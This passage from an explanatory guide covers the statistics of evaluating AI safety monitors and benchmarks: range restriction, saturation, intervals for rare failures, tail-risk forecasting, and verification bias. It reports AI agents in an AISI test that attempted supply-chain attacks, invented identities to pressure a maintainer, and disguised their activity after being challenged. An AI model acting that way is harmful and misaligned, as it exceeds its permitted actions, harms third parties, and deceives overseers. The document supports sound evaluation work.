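The formula follows from assuming that choosing people by test score changes which scores are present but not how performance depends on the score. The line relating the two keeps its slope, and performance is scattered around it as widely as before. The ratio r / √(1 − r²) compares the variation along the line with the scatter around it, so it increases in proportion to u. Solving for the new correlation gives the Case 2 formula.

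This reasoning requires a straight-line relationship, equal scatter at every score, a known spread in the full pool, and selection on the score itself. When all four conditions held in Dunbar and Linn's simulation, the formula corrected a coefficient of .398 to .577, close to the true .60. When selection was on a different measure (indirect restriction), the same formula corrected .414 to only .540. A version for indirect restriction gave .590, but it requires scores on the measure used for selection, which researchers often don't have. Dunbar and Linn expected corrections of this kind to fall short often in practice.

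Case 2 fails on the company's filtered transcripts. Removing the flagged 1% reduces the standard deviation of the scores only from 1.01 to 0.97, so u is 1.04. The corrected correlation is still 0.02, while the true value is 0.11.

The main reason is that the chance of danger doesn't rise in a straight line. It is about one in 670,000 at the harmless average, still only about one in 150 at the threshold, and 73% at a score of 4. Nearly all of the rise is in the part of the range that the filter removed, and the best-fitting line through the full pool is more than 17 times as steep as the line through the transcripts that remain. The scatter is also unequal, because almost every low-scoring transcript has an outcome of 0, while transcripts with scores near 4 are a mixture of 0s and 1s.

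A different formula could allow for a curve, but with only the filtered data, the evaluator would have to guess the curve's shape where there are no cases. It would be better to recover some of the deleted transcripts.

### The dispute over past corrections

Psychologists also disagree about how much to correct ordinary job-performance data, for which they developed these formulas. The best-known example is the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service studied for decades. In 1983 John Hunter analysed 515 of its studies. For jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between ability and supervisors' ratings was .28. Correcting for the unreliability of the ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for restriction of range raised it to .51. An influential 1998 summary used .51 as the validity of cognitive ability tests.

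Employers in these studies had not used the test scores for hiring, so any restriction was indirect. Hunter had no data on the spread of scores among applicants, so he used the spread among employees pooled across all the jobs, which gave a u of about 1.5.

Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that this was implausible. If all standard deviations in the applicant pool are set to 1, the standard deviation of test scores among the people hired is

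√(1 − r²(1 − s²))

where r is the correlation between the test and the hiring method, and s is the standard deviation of the hiring method's own scores among those hired. If a firm hires the top 30% by interview, s is about .52. With a correlation of .50 between interview and test, the test keeps 90% of its spread. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations above roughly .50 between different kinds of hiring method. To get Hunter's figure, firms would have had to hire very selectively on something that correlated at least .90 with the test.

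Sackett and colleagues also found that reviewers had often measured restriction in a few studies and applied it to all of them. In a European review of ability tests, estimates of u came from 20 of 120 studies and averaged 1.61. The corrections together raised the average validity from .29 to .62, yet 78% of the studies had tested existing employees, for whom restriction was probably much smaller. Without these corrections, Sackett and colleagues put the validity of cognitive ability tests at .31 instead of .51. Some of the difference arose because they also included newer studies with lower observed correlations.

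Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that indirect restriction would be substantial in some settings. Other critics noted that studies of existing employees and studies of applicants tend to find similar correlations, which suggests similar restriction in both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, that this evidence doesn't separate studies in which the test was used for hiring from those in which it wasn't. A 1984 review found an average validity for ability tests of .34 among existing employees, .30 in studies that followed people over time without using the test to hire them, and .26 where employers had used the test. Sackett and colleagues would predict this order, although the studies may well have differed in other ways.

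The reply has stronger evidence about the Employment Service data themselves. Sackett and colleagues applied Hunter's method, with an adjustment for pooling different jobs, to a newer set of studies covering about 38,000 people, roughly as many as Hunter's. They estimated that applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than employees'. For Hunter's older studies, a re-analysis of the original technical reports with the same adjustment put the spread among employees at .86 of that among applicants, compared with Hunter's .67. This is strong evidence against his correction, but it isn't evidence for making none, since with .86, Case 2 would still raise Sackett and colleagues' own figure for the older studies from .32 to about .37.

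Judging restriction by the spread of test scores can also understate its effect. In Dunbar and Linn's two-test example, hiring the top 30% on Z leaves X with 90% of its spread, but X's correlation with performance falls from .45 to .33. The Case 2 correction raises it only to .36. Z predicts performance in its own right, so hiring on Z also narrows the range of performance. The correlation would fall as little as X's remaining spread implies only if Z predicted performance entirely through what X measures.

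Case V, a newer correction for range restriction, allows for narrowing in both the test and the outcome, but researchers rarely know how much the range of job performance was restricted, which the correction requires. In *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, Le, Oh and colleagues (2025) estimate that restriction with an older method, then apply Case V, and test the combination on simulated data.

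In *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, Oh and Le defend correction even in an extreme case, where it raises an observed correlation of .23 for very complex jobs to .88. They point out that the corrected figure describes applicants, not the employees in the study, and that critics who call it unrealistically high haven't shown that the correction's inputs were wrong. Both points are fair, but when a correction nearly quadruples a coefficient, most of the result comes from those inputs, and someone relying on the .88 would need good evidence that they were right.

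A direct comparison avoids these assumptions. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compares the same assessment among existing and applicant customers of two financial institutions (2,942 and 2,880 people). The applicant groups were unrestricted. Validity did not differ significantly between existing customers and applicants, and correcting the existing customers' figures would probably have overestimated it. These were customers taking personality assessments, so the finding may not apply to ability tests and jobs.

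Both sides accept correction for range restriction in some cases. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, endorse it when researchers have the necessary information about the applicant pool. They disagree with Oh and his colleagues mainly about what to do without that information. An uncorrected coefficient may be an underestimate, but Sackett and colleagues expect the error to be small in most studies.

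An evaluator of AI monitors has less reason to expect that filtering barely narrowed the spread of scores. An interview and an ability test measure fairly different things, but a company's old and new monitors may both be language models reading the same transcripts with similar instructions. If the old monitor selected 30% of cases, the formula puts the spread of the new monitor's scores at .90 of its unfiltered value when the two monitors' scores correlate at .50, but at .64 when they correlate at .90. Sackett and colleagues recognise the same exception in hiring, when researchers test a new version of the method that the employer already used.

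### When nearly every model passes

The cases in a study can also be whole AI models. Developers compare models using safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers check a benchmark by correlating its scores with other measures across models. Developers train most commercial models to refuse dangerous requests before these comparisons, so there may be little variation left to correlate.

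In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models on four datasets from HELM Safety, a public benchmark suite from Stanford. These were the four that plausibly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model passed an item only if two AI judges both gave its response a perfect score. Even so, almost every model passed almost every item on three of the datasets, where the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Only the fourth, HarmBench, had enough variation for further analysis, with a pass rate of 67%.

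Stewart and colleagues call this saturation. Unlike with filtering, all the models are present, but their scores are nearly the same. Case 2 can't help, because two models that pass everything are tied even if they would behave very differently on harder requests. The same dataset might still separate weaker models well.

The variation on HarmBench also has more than one source. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. Treating direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text as three separate tendencies gave an average log-loss of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best version with one general tendency to refuse (lower is better). Results on the copyright items correlated only .45 and .60 with the other two groups, probably because reproducing a protected text depends largely on what a model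 has memorised. If nearly all models refuse the plainly dangerous requests, differences like this can make up much of the remaining variation in an overall score, and a correlation with that score could then have little to do with danger.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 on four agent-safety benchmarks, then added more models for some comparisons. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's r calculated on the models' rankings. Several correlations changed greatly as they added models.

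| Correlation between | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless agent records as harmless (R-Judge) and not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) and recognising harmless records (R-Judge) | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| General knowledge (MMLU and GPQA) and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

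Small samples account for much of the instability that might be attributed to restriction of range. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models in the first row, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, either positive or negative. Leaving out a single developer's models changed the correlation of +0.02 to a value between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. In the last row, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the correlation may not have changed.

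A comparison with a jailbreak test gives better evidence of a range problem. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training. With one jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request and tied for the top score. Scores on that template had a correlation of +0.50 with AgentHarm after adjusting for general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues averaged the results of three templates, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to +0.72. The wider spread of scores may not explain the whole rise, because averaging three templates also makes the scores steadier.

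Three of the 22 models also dropped out of the comparison because they didn't produce usable results on AgentHarm, which requires tool use. Wang and colleagues recalculated the +0.72 result using every combination of possible scores for two of the missing models, and it ranged from +0.46 to +0.78. An evaluator who knows that a few cases are missing, but not what they would have shown, can put limits on a result in the same way.

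## Gathering enough positive cases and stating the uncertainty

Even an unfiltered dataset may contain too few dangerous cases to show how well a screen works. Sensitivity depends only on the positive cases. If the company added 900,000 harmless transcripts to its 100,000, it would know the false-positive rate more precisely, but its estimate of sensitivity would still come from the same 100 dangerous transcripts.

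### What 20 cases can show

If a screen catches 18 of 20 dangerous transcripts, its estimated sensitivity is 90%. But a screen with a true sensitivity of 75% would catch at least 18 of the 20 about one time in eleven, so 20 cases are too few to rule out a sensitivity of 75%.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For proportions, a good default is the Wilson interval:

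(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of positive cases, p̂ is the share that the screen caught, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 out of 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 77% to 103%. It would give an interval of zero width if the screen had caught all 20.

| Positive cases | Caught | 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity | Transcripts needed at a base rate of 0.1% |
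|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | 10,000 |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 1,000,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many positive cases. A huge sample doesn't help if it contains few positive cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses about 4.3 billion random inputs to small language models to measure how often each model picks a given token (a word or part of one) as its next output. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times, so the relative standard error of its measured frequency is about 48%.

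### When the screen misses nothing

If the true false-negative rate is m, the chance that the screen catches all n positive cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That limit is 14% with no misses in 20 cases and 1% with no misses in 300.

Taking logarithms of (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three and usually cite Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* for it. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. For 20 cases the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure.

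Statistical software may give a higher limit for the same data. A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a rate can't be below zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence when there are no misses. For 20 cases without a miss, the upper limit is 17% instead of 14%, so an evaluator should state which limit the report uses.

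The rule also applies only when the screen misses no cases, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. With one miss, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and an evaluator needs about 474 positive cases to show a false-negative rate below 1%. A screen with a true false-negative rate of 0.5% would miss at least one of 300 cases 78% of the time, so an evaluator who plans for exactly 300 will usually fail to show that the screen meets a 1% standard, even though it does.

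An upper limit isn't a best guess, either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating what was already known about the rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updating it with the new data. The choice of prior matters a lot when the count is zero. With no misses in 20, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected false-negative rate of 4.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives 2.4%. Results from an earlier version of the monitor would be a better starting point than either, if the two versions and their test cases are similar enough. For a new kind of danger, there may be no comparable results, but the upper limit is at least easy to check.

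### Where the positive cases come from

An evaluator can wait for natural cases, which are the most realistic, but even large tests yield few of them. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a simulation based on internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 higher-severity flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If all 34 flags were correct and a second monitor caught 31 of those cases, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 77% to 97%. The cases may do harm while a company waits for more of them, and by the time it has collected a few hundred, it may be using a newer model that misbehaves in different ways.

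A quicker method is to elicit the behaviour by putting an agent in situations likely to provoke it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this in September 2026 with simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. It found that GPT-6 Astra attempted these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The positives in such a test come from a real model, but the situation is artificial, and the model may recognise it as a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that an intensive search can find examples too rare to occur in practice, and can miss likely ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

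Evaluators can also construct positives, for instance by writing a dangerous action into a harmless transcript. These may be easier to detect than natural ones. Someone asked to write a dangerous transcript will probably write a clear example, because an ambiguous one might not count. The writers and the developers of the screen may also share an idea of what danger looks like, especially if they followed the same instructions. Constructed transcripts are often short and may have quirks of style that give them away, whereas the dangerous step in a natural transcript may be surrounded by several hundred ordinary ones. However, a skilled red team, whose job is to attack the system, can write cases that are harder to detect than anything the agent does unprompted.

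A small difference in scores between constructed and natural cases can distort the measured sensitivity. In the example, dangerous transcripts score on average 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. If constructed ones scored half a standard deviation higher, the measured sensitivity would be 96% instead of 90%, and the apparent false-negative rate would be less than half the real one. Writing 1,000 of them would make the result more misleading, because the interval would narrow to about 95% to 97% and exclude the true value. An evaluator with even 20 natural cases should run the screen on them separately and compare their scores with those of the constructed ones.

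Oversampling means giving positive cases a larger share of the test set than they have in the pool. The company could test its screen on all 100 dangerous transcripts and a random 100 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same on average if selection doesn't depend on the screen's score. Phi rises because the test set is balanced, and the company needs to convert precision back to the real base rate. Oversampling saves the work of processing harmless transcripts but adds no information about sensitivity. Copying 20 dangerous transcripts 50 times produces 1,000 rows but no new cases.

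| Source of positives | Estimated sensitivity | Correlation | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for natural cases | Right for this pool on average, but imprecise for a long time | As in deployment, if harmless cases are in proportion | Highest |
| Eliciting | More precise, but describes the provoked cases | Usually higher, because positives are more common | Real behaviour in an artificial situation |
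| Constructing | As precise as the budget allows, and often too high | Higher for the same reason, and again if positives are too obvious | Lowest |
| Oversampling natural cases | Unchanged on average | Higher | Real cases in an unreal mix |

It is easy to include too few harmless cases. With only 100 of them and one false alarm, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Across the company's 99,900 harmless transcripts, that means between about 180 and 5,400 false alarms.

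### How often the behaviour occurs

The same arithmetic applies to the frequency of the behaviour itself. If an agent does nothing dangerous in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 dangerous events. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials with no dangerous behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, the model set-ups that each completed 480 runs without misbehaving could still have a rate of up to 0.6% across those test conditions. For any one condition, which had 20 runs, the rate could be as high as 14%.

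Combining upper limits gives an estimate that is too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns. Suppose an agent has had 1,000 clean trials and its monitor has caught 20 out of 20 constructed attacks. The upper limits are 0.3% for the event rate and 14% for the monitor's miss rate, and multiplying them gives about 4,200 undetected events in 10 million uses. For the true number to be that high, both rates would have to be near their limits, which is much less likely than 5%. It would be better to combine the full range of plausible values for each rate and then take the upper limit of the result.

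Runs are expensive, so it makes sense to do more of them where the uncertainty is greatest. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running until the results are precise or stable enough. Anyone using a stopping rule like this should report it, because the Wilson interval and the rule of three both assume that the results didn't influence the number of runs.

### Ten runs, not 19 actions

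These calculations also need the right unit. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. AISI counted 19 such actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the figure of 19 on 4 August.

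The run is the unit of analysis because it is what AISI repeated. An agent that has already made one fake account is far more likely to make another, so two actions in the same run aren't separate evidence about how often agents start misbehaving. The share of runs affected is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14% if the runs are independent. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 0.156 actions per run, which readers could easily misread as 15.6% of runs.

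The 122 runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt, which led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits. The amount of information lost to this dependence is unknown, but if the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to roughly 3.6% to 18%.

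The 8.2% isn't the rate for any particular model, either.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 6.6% (one-sided) |

These intervals also treat the runs as independent. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 in more of the runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and the public versions of these models have their filters on.

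The ten runs would be valuable for testing a monitor because they contain details that someone constructing cases might leave out. For example, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But even a monitor that caught all ten could have a false-negative rate of up to 26%, or more if the overlap between runs means they count as fewer than ten separate cases.

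### Forecasting from a small test

The rule of three uses only the fact that the behaviour never appeared in the test. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same test by measuring how close each query came to producing the behaviour. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. This probability can be well above zero even for a query that has never produced a bad answer.

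Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

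Jones and colleagues' forecast works like this:

1. Draw a test set of m queries from the same source as the queries in deployment, where there will be n of them.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or, for one specific wording, by reading its probability directly from the model.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high, and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
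5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the score ψ = −(ln n + b)/a for the worst query to expect in deployment. Convert this back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a large sample roughly follows a Gumbel distribution. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

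In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the worst query has a probability of 0.001. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore have a −ln p of 3.89, which is a probability of about 2%, or about 20 times the highest in the test.

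Jones and colleagues also use the extended line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is bad. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which extrapolates from ordinary queries instead of the most extreme ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

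| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method is clearly better than the alternative, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

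Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku that is closer to what an evaluator would want. They sampled full answers and checked whether each contained a key piece of dangerous information. They then looked at cases in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but at least one query in the simulated deployment did. The forecasts flagged 75% of these cases. As a screen, the forecast therefore has a sensitivity of 75%, but anyone relying on it would also need to know its false-positive rate.

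Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it answers harmfully more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered model. If 250 of 500 altered answers are harmful, and the original model was on average 0.0002 times as likely to give them, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and an AI judge that can recognise harmful answers.

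### Scoring the forecasts

How good a forecast is depends partly on how the evaluator scores its errors. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million. Squared error gives the same penalty to a forecast of zero as to a forecast of two in a million, although a forecast of zero means the event will never happen. Squared error on a logarithmic scale distinguishes between them, but it gives the forecast of zero an infinite penalty. This is a practical problem because some estimation methods often return zero for the rarest events.

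Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite. If q is the true probability and p the forecast, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

Multiplying this by q^(α − 2) makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same for a rare event as for a very rare one. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for underestimating than for overestimating. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about the same, and at α = 2 the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold overestimate.

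Parulekar and Liu's own estimation method was generally more accurate when α weighted both kinds of error about equally. When α weighted underestimates much more heavily, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator should therefore fix α before seeing any results. There is a good case for setting α above 1.5 for dangerous behaviour, which further favours Jones and colleagues' method. That method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

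Calculating the score requires the true probability, so it can rank methods on a benchmark but can't check a forecast about a deployment that hasn't happened. Parulekar and Liu's evidence comes from models with one to four layers, which are far smaller than commercial models, and it concerns single tokens rather than harmful actions.

### Where extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to 10 million uses spans four, and one to a billion uses spans six. They expect the line to continue, but it is fitted to only the ten highest scores, and a small error in its slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. Those ten scores may also miss the real tail. If one query in a million contains some unusual trigger, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, and the other scores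 may show no sign of it.

The method also depends on deployment queries resembling the test queries. Users who want dangerous answers will change their wording until something works, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can make a large difference. One request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but the worst of 25 paraphrases had a 19% chance.

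Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst cases in a held-out set of queries. But that set was only about twice as large as the one they forecast from, and because they split the paraphrases at random, both sets would have contained versions of the same requests. This test is much easier than forecasting for a new population of users.

Finally, the calculation assumes that uses don't affect one another. In the AISI incident, later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on the public internet. A thousand test runs isolated from one another would have given no estimate of how often that happens.

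## Finding the cases the screen missed

To calculate sensitivity, an evaluator needs to know how many dangerous transcripts the screen flagged and how many it passed. But reviewers usually read only the transcripts it flagged. If the company's reviewers read all 1,089 flagged transcripts and nothing else, they will find 90 dangerous ones, all of them flagged, so the screen's apparent sensitivity will be 90 out of 90. Any screen that flagged at least one dangerous transcript would get the same perfect result if checked this way.

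Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when a test's result influences which patients doctors check for the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of prostate cancer in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of a certain protein is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

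Reading only the flagged transcripts distorts the false-positive rate too. The screen flagged all 999 harmless transcripts that the reviewers saw, so the rate appears to be 100% instead of 1%. Precision is still 8.3%, because it is calculated only from flagged transcripts. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that precision stays unbiased as long as only the test's result determines which patients doctors check.

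### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983. It works only if reviewers have checked some of the cases that the screen passed:

1. Find the share of reviewed flagged cases that are dangerous, and multiply it by the number of all flagged cases.
2. Do the same for the cases that the screen passed.
3. Divide the first result by the sum of the two. This is the corrected sensitivity.

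Cronin and Vickers apply the correction to an invented study of 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 58%. The correction estimates 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans (50/75 × 100) and 50 among all 400 with normal scans (5/40 × 400). This lowers sensitivity to 57% and raises specificity to 91%. The uncorrected figures overstate both how many cancers the scan catches and how often it raises false alarms.

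The correction assumes that whether a transcript is reviewed depends only on the screen's result, so the unflagged transcripts that reviewers read must be as likely to be dangerous as the ones they didn't. Suppose the company's reviewers read 1,000 unflagged transcripts because customers had complained about them, and found five of the ten missed cases. The correction would scale five up to 495, giving an estimated sensitivity of 15%. If they had instead read the 1,000 shortest unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the estimate would be 100%.

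An evaluator who knows why reviewers opened each transcript can apply the correction separately to complaints and to everything else. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a similar extension for patients whose further testing depended on three screening tests. De Groot and colleagues also recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing outcome several times using everything known about the patient. These methods all assume that the recorded information explains who was checked, and an evaluator can't test that assumption with the data. The evaluator can make it true by choosing at random which unflagged transcripts to review.

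### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged transcripts. If the 98,911 include ten missed cases, the expected number in the sample is 0.1, and the reviewers have a 90% chance of finding none. If they find none, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%, the same as before the audit.

The upper limit on the number of missed cases is more informative. By the rule of three, if a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts contains no dangerous ones, up to about 0.3% of all unflagged transcripts, or 296, could still be dangerous. Since the screen caught 90 cases, its sensitivity could be as low as 90/386, or 23%.

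| Random reviews, none dangerous | Missed cases, 95% upper limit | Lowest sensitivity supported | Chance of a clean sample if ten were missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 296 | 23% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 59 | 60% | 60% |
| 13,000 | 23 | 80% | 24% |

The company therefore needs about 13,000 clean reviews to support a sensitivity of at least 80%. It probably won't get them, even though the true sensitivity is 90%, because a sample that large has a 76% chance of including at least one of the ten missed cases. If the sample includes exactly one, the audit could support only a sensitivity of at least 71%.

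A miss in the smaller sample has a much larger effect. One dangerous transcript among 1,000 stands for 99 in the pool, so the corrected sensitivity is 48%. Two would lower it to 31%. A sample of this size cannot produce the true value of 90%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on searches for relevant documents, notes that such estimates are biased. Here the estimate would average about 95% over many repeated audits.

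Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A study of a swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, but finding just one would have cut this to 70%. A heart-disease study found 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the result by only three percentage points. The stability of the estimate depends more on the number of missed cases found than on the total number of patients. They also simulated a study of 5,000 people, about 10% of whom had the definitive test. Five repetitions gave corrected AUCs from 0.55 to 0.85, when the true value was 0.75.

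Audits are easier when misses are more common. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that compiles and runs AI models, checked 600 records that an initial filter had discarded and found four that the filter should have kept. Scaling this up to all the discarded records gives about 45 misses, compared with 264 relevant reports that passed the filter, so the filter's estimated sensitivity is 85%, with an interval from 70% to 95%. About one in 150 discarded records was a miss, whereas only one in 9,900 of the company's unflagged transcripts is dangerous.

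### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed cases tend to have fairly high scores. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, eight of the ten missed transcripts are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists cases that barely passed or failed among the transcripts worth sampling. To turn such a sample into an estimate, an evaluator has to weight each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection.

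Suppose reviewers read 500 of the top 5,000 transcripts and 500 of the other 93,911. Each dangerous transcript they find in the top group represents 10, and each one they find in the rest represents about 188. If they find one in the top group and none in the rest, the estimate is ten missed cases and a sensitivity of 90%. Reviewing 1,000 transcripts this way gives about as precise an estimate of the number of missed cases as reviewing 2,200 chosen at random.

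Sampling mainly near the threshold doesn't improve the worst case, though. If an evaluator reviews 500 low-scoring transcripts and finds nothing, there could still be up to about 560 missed cases among the rest, compared with 296 in the whole pool after 1,000 random reviews that find nothing. If the screen gives very low scores to some kind of dangerous behaviour, an evaluator who samples this way will probably not find it.

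In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested a keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate the 33% figure from a sample, they used a separate classifier to score the comments the filter had passed, then grouped them by score. They labelled a few comments from each group and used those labels to decide where more labelling would reduce the uncertainty most.

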